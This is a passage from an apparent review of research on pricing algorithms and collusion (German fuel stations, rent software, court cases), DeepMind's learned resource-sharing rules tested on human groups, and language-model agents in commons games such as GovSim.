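Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, Lee, and Tran and Yu all use Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, which is not calibrated to a real market. Repeating the experiment with newer models therefore doesn't test whether the results would hold under realistic market conditions. Papers about this simulated market are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A test with demand and costs estimated from a real industry would reduce both problems.

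## Pricing algorithms in actual markets

In most simulations where sellers have learned to charge high prices, researchers invented the customers and costs. Field studies involve real customers and costs, but researchers can rarely see the software that sets the prices. The best-known field study covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

### Petrol stations in Germany

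*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how pricing software affected German fuel stations' margins, the gap between pump and wholesale prices. The stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so the researchers had a nearly complete record. The same data let pricing software follow rivals as closely as the simulated sellers do, which is not possible in every industry.

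No public record shows which stations bought software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), lists four signs: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week with the clearest break at each station. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

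Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. Suppose 60% of brand A's stations adopt and 10% of brand B's do, and margins rise by 0.4 cents per litre more at brand A. If the software is the only reason for the difference, a 50-point gap in adoption produces 0.4 cents, so adoption raises a station's margin by 0.8 cents per litre. The method fails if brand A's headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its national pricing strategy.

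After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted. Both findings have held since the first drafts, but the percentages have changed. The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors put the increases at 9% and 28% respectively, and the 2021 version by Assad, Clark and colleagues raised the second figure to 38%. Clark and Ershov give the figures for the accepted article. MSI's announcement of a later talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives a lower figure.

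| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margin after adoption | Rise where all local stations adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 version | about 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted article | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| 2024 talk | | | 30% (two or three stations) |

The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four, which may explain part of the change. The 38% it reported amounted to 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The older figures are still in use, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 review, attributes the 28% figure to the 2024 article.

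### What could explain the higher margins

In the study, the software did not raise margins at stations without competitors. If it raised margins elsewhere merely by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too, so it probably weakened competition.

Two further results resemble those in the simulations. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. Where both stations had adopted, each also became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately. Part of that increase follows from the method, which identifies adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals. But the stations did not become more likely to follow price rises, and the method does not explain that difference.

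The details of the German stations' behavior fit the simulated Q-learning programs less well. In the audit of those programs, a forced price rise set off a price war almost as reliably as a forced cut, while the German stations reacted differently to rises and cuts. Q-learning would also be too slow, taking more than a century at the hourly price changes that Frick cites for this market. The stations' software may have started with an advantage, since Clark and Ershov report that developers first train it on past prices and sales.

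The researchers did not observe the software. Clark and Ershov infer from promotional material that many of these products use reinforcement learning. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes the known petrol-pricing programs as neural networks that rely on existing data sets instead of learning by interacting with the market. The researchers also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the developer might have coordinated their prices, a different problem from two independent programs learning to cooperate.

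Readers have drawn different conclusions from the study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on dangers from interacting AI systems, concludes that the 2020 figures "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their prices to collude. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), the economist Joseph Harrington accepts that the study found harm to competition, but writes that nobody has yet documented collusion by self-learning algorithms in an actual market. Harrington's reading fits the evidence better, because the higher margins are well supported but collusion is only one of several mechanisms that could produce them.

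### Fast sellers and fixed rules

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) studied hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model, this difference alone raises prices, even without learning or collusion.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4. The monopoly price is 6. Now suppose one seller sets its price once a week, and the other uses a program that immediately responds with the price that earns its seller the most. The slow seller knows that if it raises its price, the program will raise its price too, so it charges 4.29 and the program charges 4.07. The fast seller has the lower price and the higher profit,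 33.2 against 32.1, and both earn more than the 32 each earns when they set prices at the same time.

The effect is much larger if the program matches the slow seller's price. The slow seller then does best by charging the full 6. A researcher who saw only the prices would see one seller follow every cut at once, as at the German stations, although neither seller is punishing the other. Matching alone cannot explain the German pattern, because a program that matches cuts would also match rises. In this model one fast seller is also enough to raise prices, whereas German margins did not change when only one station adopted a pricing algorithm. But in the first version of the example the average price rises by less than 5%, which could be hard to detect.

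*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022), an article written for lawyers, argues that research on pricing algorithms has focused almost entirely on collusion and missed the harm that occurs without it. In such cases, a competition authority would find no agreement or punishment scheme.

The economist Leon Musolff found patterns of price changes on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, or collusion without communication. Many of the pricing tools that Amazon sellers use follow rules written by people. Werner cites a survey of companies that sell pricing tools, in which 27% said theirs learn by themselves and 44% offered simpler methods such as fixed rules. Some large firms, including the Chinese retailer Alibaba, use reinforcement learning, but a simulation of two self-learning programs does not represent a typical pair of online sellers.

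In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants built their own pricing algorithms, and prices exceeded the one-round competitive level even when participants had no help. Prices rose further when the software nudged participants to avoid price wars or offered them ready-made algorithms. Advice from a language model had no clear effect beyond that of the nudge. A software company's default settings could therefore affect prices even if its product does not learn.

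### Hotel managers and recommended prices

Simulated sellers always charge the price their program chooses. Developers of pricing software for German petrol stations say that most of their customers also let it run without human intervention. In many hotels, the software only recommends a price, and a manager decides what to charge.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that hotel managers are slow to change prices. A summary from Wagner's university, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, attributes this to the large number of recommendations they receive. In the paper's model, this reluctance gives the software an incentive to bias its recommendations, and managers then set prices that do not maximize profit.

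Suppose a room costs €100, the most profitable price is €104, and the manager ignores any recommendation less than €5 away from the current price. The manager would ignore an accurate recommendation of €104, leaving the price €4 too low, but would follow a recommendation of €105, which is only €1 too high. The manager may, however, learn that the recommendations are exaggerated and discount them.

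Garcia and colleagues estimated how much hotels lose in this way and what they would gain from full automation. Although they did not study collusion, their result matters for applying the pricing simulations to hotels. A program and a person set prices together in such a market, so a simulation of the program alone may predict the wrong prices. For example, if a recommendation to match a rival's price cut goes unread for a day, the rival profits from the cut for longer, and high prices become harder to sustain.

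### Algorithms against people

Field data rarely show what prices people would have set in a market where algorithms set them. Werner compared algorithmic and human pricing in an online experiment. Two or three sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less, and sellers tied at the lowest price split the customers equally. Production cost nothing. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

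Werner trained Q-learning programs against each other in ten million simulation runs for each market size. For the mixed markets, Werner then chose a program that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after a disruption. The program did not learn during the experiment. The 313 participants played three games against changing partners, and each round had a 5% chance of being the last.

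| Algorithms in the market | Average price, two sellers | Average price, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not change the price significantly, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. German markets with two stations showed the same pattern. The three-seller results match Germany less well, because the price was as high with two algorithms as with three. Groups of three people also charged more with practice, and by their third game they averaged 2.40, about the same as three algorithms.

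The chosen program's simple strategy can explain the results in the mixed markets. It charges 4 if all sellers charged 4 in the previous round, or if all charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. A person facing one such program can charge 4 every round and earn 120 a round (4 × 30). The person could instead exploit the program by alternating between 1 and 3. When both charge 1, the person earns 30. The program then returns to 4, and the person charges 3, takes all 60 customers and earns 180. This averages 105 a round, so cooperating earns more.

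Against two such programs, cooperating earns 4 × 20 = 80 a round, while exploiting them earns 20 and 180 in alternate rounds, or 100 on average. Werner estimates that 48% of people facing two programs cooperated in the last game and only 29% exploited them, so many failed to find the best response. In markets with two people and one program, both people had to charge 4 at the same time to restore high prices. They usually failed to do so, which explains the low average price of 1.32.

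The programs needed very long training. With the settings Werner used for two sellers, a program still chooses at random 2% of the time after about 390 million rounds. Werner argues that a firm would train its program in a simulated market and then use it unchanged. The firm, like the regulator, would then face the problem of transfer, because its profits would depend on how accurately its own simulator represents customers and rivals.

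Werner also decided which sellers used an algorithm, whereas real firms choose for themselves. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher at first when participants could hand over the decision completely, but both the use of the algorithm and the prices fell in later games. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence that algorithms promote collusion when people are free to reject them.

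### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They estimate from their own records how sales depend on price, choose the price that would maximise profit under that estimate, and repeat this as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, May 2026) shows that this can lead to prices above the competitive level even though the sellers ignore each other.

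The two sellers from the earlier example illustrate how. Each really loses 2 units of sales when it raises its price by 1 and its rival's price stays the same. If the two prices tend to rise together, however, the rival's increase sends some customers back, and a seller that leaves the rival out of its estimate sees a smaller loss. It concludes that its customers care less about price than they do, and charges more:

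estimated loss of sales = 2 − (average rise in the rival's price when one's own rises by 1)

settled price = 12 / (1 + estimated loss of sales)

| Average rise in the rival's price | Estimated loss of sales | Settled price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 (competitive) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 (monopoly) |

The two prices can start to move together by accident. Suppose both sellers begin by independently trying random prices around 3. Each finds that a higher price would be more profitable, so both raise their prices. Their records now contain a period in which the two prices rose together, which makes customers look less sensitive to price and leads to further increases. Baek and colleagues prove that this effect does not fade under their assumptions. If both sellers start from the same average price and vary it very little, they end at 6 when they start below 4 or above 6, but stay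 at 5 when they start there.

This doesn't happen from every starting point. The proof covers sellers that begin with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price. With two sellers, it always covers more than a quarter of the possible pairs of starting prices. If the starting prices fall within a randomly chosen common range, the chance that the proof covers them is at least a quarter and grows with the number of sellers. With Q-learning, by contrast, adding sellers made high prices harder to reach.

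The effect may disappear if sellers keep experimenting with their prices. Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and co-authors, in which each seller keeps varying its price randomly and independently. Prices then settle at the competitive level unless something else, such as imitation, links the sellers.

Baek and colleagues also ran simulations calibrated to the rental market in Greater Boston. They took the demand estimates and market structure from a study by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, so the simulated apartments and tenants vary as real ones do. Prices above the competitive level emerged quickly and under a wide range of starting conditions.

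The researchers chose each apartment's cost so that the observed rents would be the competitive ones. The simulation therefore cannot show whether Boston's rents are already too high, only that they could rise if landlords set them this way. The simulation's demand comes from data, but the landlords' pricing method is an assumption. Testing that assumption would require knowing what software landlords use and whether each landlord's estimates of demand show the predicted error.

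### Rent-setting software in court

The leading legal dispute over pricing software concerns landlords who use RealPage, an American company that collects data from them and recommends rents. Tenants began to sue RealPage and many of its customers in 2022, claiming that the landlords had agreed not to compete. According to one complaint, the landlords also staggered lease end dates to avoid having many empty apartments at once. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 such lawsuits by 2023.

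Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts than other buildings, which suggests that the software responded better to demand. But where more landlords used it, rents were higher, even in buildings without it. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites a later version of their study as finding that a shared algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. That paper studies companies that use large batteries to bid in electricity markets, using data that show which supplier built each bid. Bids built by the same supplier moved together more than bids built by different ones. This avoids the main gap in the petrol study, though bids that move together are not necessarily too high.

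Harrington proposes a way to tell from prices whether firms agreed to adopt a shared algorithm. In the model, a supplier that serves firms acting independently designs software that responds better to demand but doesn't raise their average price. If the firms have an agreement, the supplier acts like a cartel manager, and users' average price rises with the number of users. The German petrol results would look suspicious under this test if all the stations in a market had the same supplier, but nobody observed whether they did. The test also depends on the model's assumptions about demand and about how suppliers earn money. Harrington discloses having worked for a defendant in a related hotel case after starting the study.

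The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' current private data to calculate rents and would let RealPage train it only on private data at least a year old. New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrict competition. *The Perils of Algorithmic Pricing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that trial judges dismissed several claims in the hotel cases, including those against the software company Cendyn and its customers. The defendants had argued that the plaintiffs showed no agreement and that hotels were free to ignore the recommended prices.

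These measures address shared suppliers, shared data and agreements, so they would not stop the landlords in Baek and colleagues' simulation, who use only their own records and have made no agreement.

### Simulations as a tool for competition authorities

Simulated collusion has so far influenced official reports more than court decisions. Under most competition laws, collusion is illegal only if firms communicate or agree in some way, so two programs that learned by themselves to keep prices high would probably not break the law. A British government panel wrote in 2019 that the law might have to change if more evidence emerged that algorithms coordinate on their own. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if such evidence appeared, firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the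 law might also cover the companies that design the software. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reviews later laws and enforcement in seven large economies.

Like Calvano and colleagues, Clark and Ershov would test pricing software in simulated markets. They would do so before firms use it, and would flag any program that answers a rival's price cut with a price war in order to keep prices high. One difficulty is that programs can start price wars for reasons other than punishment, as the audit of Q-learning programs shows. Every seller in Baek and colleagues' model would also pass the test, because a program that ignores its rivals cannot retaliate. An authority would avoid both problems by running the programs together and checking whether their prices exceed the competitive level.

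Clark and Ershov also recommend a census of the software that petrol stations use. This would be cheaper than any simulation and show whether neighbouring stations share a supplier. Researchers could also combine it with the existing price records to check how well they had identified adopters.

Authorities can sometimes test a rule on the market itself. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) measures the effect of a German reform of petrol pricing that began on 1 April 2026. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, while margins on diesel did not change significantly. The petrol increase was larger than the 3.2 cents that Assad and colleagues had attributed to pricing software in two-station markets, but it weakened over time. A comparison over a few weeks cannot fully separate the reform from other events at the time, but it does measure how real stations and their software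 responded to the rule.

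## Resource-sharing rules trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

The German petrol reform showed how firms respond to a rule, but only after it had become law. Researchers can test a rule earlier, though less realistically, on paid volunteers. The AI Economist tested a learned tax this way, but its simulated taxpayers had not been fitted to records of human play. A group at DeepMind fits simulated players to such records, trains a rule on those players, and then tests the rule on new groups of people.

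### A rule designed to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used the method in an investment game, a four-player version of the public goods game. Each round, the common fund grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players. One player, called the head, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, called the tail players, each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

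Suppose the tail players receive 2 coins each and contribute both, while the head contributes 5 of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Head gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (by coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian (by the fraction of one's own coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

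The head player makes a profit only under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute more but head players did not, which kept the fund small.

The researchers trained neural networks on data from about 4,000 pilot participants to predict what a person would contribute next. They gave these virtual players a voting formula based on the pilot, in which participants had mostly preferred the rule that paid them more relative to their endowment. A learning system then searched for a rule that would win the virtual players' votes. The rule it found pays people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

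New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted on which to play again for money. The learned rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. Where endowments were most unequal, it won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result statistically indistinguishable from a tie. It won 62.4% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received.

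### Replacing human-like players with rational ones

Another experiment in the 2022 study tested whether the human data were necessary. The researchers trained a second rule in the same way, but on programs that had learned to maximise their own earnings. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human-like players.

The rule trained on rational, reward-maximising agents paid mainly the tail players, who hold three of the four votes. When people played under it, the head player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. With equal endowments, the two rules were about equally popular. The agents were therefore an adequate substitute for people when endowments were equal but a poor one when they were unequal, which is the case that matters for taxes.

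Human data may not always be needed, though. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later trained a rule for the same game entirely on simulated learners, and it also encouraged real people to contribute. In both studies, the researchers tested the rule on people to find out whether their simulated players were good enough.

### A pool that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round regardless of what they did before. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a common-pool resource, which people can use up. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a sharing rule allocates units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which cannot recover once it reaches zero.

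If the rule always offers the whole pool, players can keep 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%, of every offer without shrinking it. Keeping more is costly for the group:

| Share kept by everyone | Pool at the start of round 10 | Total kept over 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 200 | 2,286 |
| 40% | 42 | 500 |
| 50% | 8 | 333 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 |

An equal rule offers every player a quarter of the pool, while a proportional rule divides it according to what each player returned in the previous round. For example, if the players return 30, 20, 10 and 0 units, the pool grows to 84. The equal rule offers 21 to each, and the proportional rule offers 42, 28, 14 and 0.

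Under the equal rule, returning a unit increases a player's own next offer by only 0.35 units, so a player does better by leaving the returning to others. Under the proportional rule, the increase is the full 1.4 units as long as every player's offer comes from its own returns and the pool is below its maximum. But a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so it has nothing to return and is permanently excluded.

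### Virtual players trained on 537 games

To build the virtual players, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games that people played under random rules, hand-written rules and an early learned rule. They trained a neural network to predict what share of an offer a player would return from the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. The network also had a memory of earlier rounds.

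The researchers picked four versions of the network from this training, choosing ones that earned a lot under hand-written rules and little under the random rule in simulations. This is a questionable way to select a model of people, because a version can meet both conditions without being the best at predicting how new participants play. In 2022 they had used data from 384 separate participants to choose between settings.

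The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a rule that maximised the total kept by four virtual players over 40 rounds. If the network simulating the players wrongly predicted that people return everything after an unusually large offer, the learned rule would make many such offers and do very well in the simulation, but a trial with people would expose the mistake.

### Results with 160 groups

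In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The mixed rule averages the equal and proportional offers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the players' total earnings and is 0 when all players earn the same.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
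| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The last row is uncertain because the paper gives the figure as 55% "of these", which would be 36% of all games if "these" means the 26 games that lasted. But 55% of 26 is not a whole number, while 55% of all 40 games is 22, so the correct figure may be 55% of all games.

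Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. But the reported test statistic (z = 3.25) implies that a randomly chosen group under the learned rule would beat one under the proportional rule only about 71% of the time. The corresponding figures are 78% against the mixed rule and 91% against the equal rule.

The learned rule divides a large pool roughly equally, but gives more of a small pool to players who return more. It typically excludes a player who returns nothing for one to five rounds, then makes a generous offer to bring that player back. This penalises free-riding without the permanent exclusions of the proportional rule.

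### How well the simulation predicted people

Koster and colleagues compared the simulated and real games on total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The two sets of results overlap closely in their plots. The real games had new participants, so the comparison is an out-of-sample test, but the rules were not entirely new to the virtual players. Their 537 training games included many mixtures of equal and proportional sharing, and 234 used a prototype of the learned rule.

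A second experiment provided a harder test. The researchers wrote a simple rule that imitates the learned one by mixing equal and proportional offers. The weight on equal sharing is

w = (pool / 200)²²

At 200 units, w is 1 and everyone receives the same offer. w falls to 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.01 at 160, so the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. Simulations with the virtual players, which had never trained on games with this rule, predicted that it would do about as well as the learned rule. In tests with 40 groups per rule, total earnings under the two rules did not differ significantly, and both rules beat the proportional one. This is good evidence that the virtual players can predict responses to a rule somewhat different from those in their training data.

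The researchers then retrained the virtual players on 990 games and used them to train an improved rule. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, groups earned more under the improved rule than under the simple one, but players were more equal under the simple rule. If one group were picked at random from each rule, the group under the improved rule would have the higher earnings about 61% of the time.

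Participants nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. However, the researchers had explained how the simple rule works, whereas they told players under the learned rule only that the manager aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. Participants may therefore have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained. This is still useful to governments, which could explain the simple rule to the public but would struggle to explain a neural network.

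The simulation's longest-range predictions remain untested. If games could go on indefinitely, the virtual players would keep the pool going for 271 rounds on average under the learned rule, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one. No human group played a single game for more than about 40 rounds. In a fourth experiment, though, the same groups played three games in a row, and the improved rule's advantage over the proportional rule grew. The improved rule would win about 64% of random pairings with the proportional rule in the first game and 89% in the third.

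Imitation may work this well only in simple games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) trained networks to copy human play in a cooperative card game where players give each other hints. The copies picked up conventions that people share with AI players, but not those specific to people. When copies of human players played together, they scored zero in every game. In the pool game, each player makes one choice a round and sees everything relevant, so a copy can go wrong in far fewer ways.

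### Cleaning a river under observation

Another way to test learning agents is to put people in the same game and compare behaviour. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with the game Clean Up in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Five players collect apples from an orchard, and the apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Any player can clean the river but has to leave the orchard to do so.

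In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning record. The experiment involved 120 people in 24 groups, and each group played seven two-minute games per condition. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition.

Agents that care only about apples usually fail to cooperate in Clean Up, so the researchers added a reputation term to the reward:

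r = apples and penalties − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. With the typical values α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent loses 2.7 points for being one unit below the average and 0.18 for being one unit above it. It therefore mainly avoids looking lazy and, to a small extent, being exploited. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

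| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Being able to identify each other changed the behaviour of people and agents in the same direction on all four measures. Both cleaned more, took turns more and were less likely to divide the river into territories. Anonymous human groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues' statement that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong for people.

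The agents overstate the effect of identifiability, which raised their scores by 78% and people's by 25%. An authority that used the agents to estimate the benefit of publishing every fishing boat's catch would expect about three times the gain seen in people. Part of the gap may come from the game settings, because in the version people played, apples regrew faster and the river could become more polluted before growth stopped.

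### Whether the motive was chosen to fit

The anonymity effect is nearly built into the agents' design. Their added reward depends on how their cleaning compares with that of others, and the anonymous condition corrupts the information needed for that comparison. Earlier experiments had also found that people contribute less when anonymous, so the researchers had good reason to expect this result before they chose the motive.

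Turn-taking is better evidence, because nothing in the reward formula specifies when or where to clean. It matters whether the model's prediction came before the human result, and the two accounts of the experiment present the order differently. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, describe turn-taking as a prediction that they then tested on people. The 2025 paper uses the same data and results but starts with the human findings, presents the model as reproducing them, and acknowledges that other models might do so too.

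Even a genuine prediction of turn-taking would not show that reputation causes it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn in this game. A player in the orchard who sees someone leave the river soon notices fewer apples, and learns when to go and clean. The colours and cleaning records could also help people coordinate even if they did not care what others thought of them. But participants reported more concern about others' opinions of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8), which supports the reputation account.

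The researchers argue that other motives used in Clean Up, such as a dislike of unequal rewards, would not produce the anonymity effect, but do not report testing this. They could train agents with each motive, fix all the settings, and predict how people would behave on a new map where dividing the river is easier than taking turns. They could also show people the cleaning records without revealing which player each record belongs to. If cooperation remained high, information would be a better explanation than reputation.

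### From a field of flowers to a fishery

The people in these experiments had little at stake. In the pool game, a point was worth 0.8 pence, so a player's equal share of 40 perfectly sustainable rounds would come to about £4.60. Participants were recruited from the United Kingdom and the United States and spent less than an hour on the task. A fishing crew that has to repay a loan this month, by contrast, might not wait five rounds for a generous offer.

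Short experiments can also fail to show that an effect fades. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people in a common-pool game a default amount to extract. A low default reduced extraction at first, but extraction then returned to the level of a group without a default. Koster and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that the effect of their rule does not fade over three games, though three games are far shorter than several fishing seasons.

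A larger difference is that players could not evade the rule, because the program recorded every unit they returned. Suppose players reported their own returns under the simple rule. Three return 20 units each and report this honestly, while the fourth returns 10 but reports 20. The pool grows to 98 units, and the rule is almost purely proportional for a pool of that size. The fourth player receives 24.5 units instead of the 14 an honest report would have brought, and also keeps the 10 units falsely reported as returned. Simulations with the virtual players could not have revealed this problem, because nobody in the training data had been able to lie.

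The players also could not renegotiate the rule or move to another pool. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a future rule may act differently to influence that rule. They add that models based on imitation can miss sudden shifts by a whole group, such as the spread of telephones once enough people own one. A fishing community could shift similarly if a few crews started cheating and the others followed.

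The type of rule may also need to change. Hertz and colleagues point out that long-lasting fisheries mostly regulate where, when and how people fish, rather than how much they catch. The pool game has no places or seasons, so the learning system could only discover rules about quantities.

A field trial could randomly assign fishing cooperatives to the simple rule, a proportional rule or their existing arrangements. Researchers would publish the simulation's predictions beforehand, measure fish stocks independently of the crews' reports, and follow the cooperatives for several seasons. They would count cheating, departures and rule changes as results, whereas the analysis of the online games excluded the roughly 10% in which a player dropped out.

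Such a trial would have to be large. Koster and colleagues used 80 groups per rule to compare the improved and simple rules, and cooperatives differ from each other much more than groups of online players do. The researchers suggest starting where mistakes do less harm, such as in amusement park queues. Visitors there could jump the queue, complain or leave, which players in the pool game could not do.

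## Language models as stand-ins for people in social dilemmas

Koster and colleagues needed records of 537 games to build virtual players that could predict how people would share a pool. A language model can play without such records because its training text contains a great deal about how people bargain, quarrel and keep promises.

Using language models as stand-ins for people saves a lot of work. Ye and colleagues point out that agent-based modellers used to write every social tendency by hand, including when an agent cooperates, whom it talks to and what it remembers. LLM agents can talk to each other, which matters because people often solve social dilemmas by talking. They are also cheaper, since testing one sharing rule on 80 groups of four people means paying 320 participants, while simulated groups require paying only for computing time.

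Language models used as stand-ins for voters, taxpayers or fishing crews have to behave like people, whereas those in the pricing experiments only had to behave like pricing software.

### A fishery run by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called GovSim. Five LLM agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons.

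The agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each catches 11 tons, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tons at the start of the next three months, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this fishery and on two equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, and several models never sustained it past the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. When a greedy newcomer joined after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%.

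The researchers traced most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. The results were therefore evidence about the language models of 2024, and only weak evidence about fishing communities. Later improvements are also weak evidence about these communities, because a model that gets better at projecting fish stocks will sustain more fisheries whether or not it has become more like a fisher.

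Some newer results look much better. In a similar game by Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four equal players using GPT-5 or o3 sustained the resource in all five runs. But so did players using GPT-4o, the model that had managed 53% in GovSim, so part of the improvement must come from the game. In GovSim, agents are rewarded only for what they catch. In Borah's game, each player earns

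payoff = (amount taken) / 3 + (amount left) / 4

Taking another $3 earns a player 1 point but lowers the score of each of the four players by 0.75 points. The player's immediate net gain is only 0.25 points, so the player is less tempted to overuse the resource.

Borah then gave one player more power. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the others took, and a "king" does the same with no limit on how much to take. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds:

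| Model | Equal players | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 did equally well except when one player could take everything, in which case they had opposite results. A modeller who wanted to know whether a fishery can survive one dominant company could therefore get either answer, depending on which model they used.

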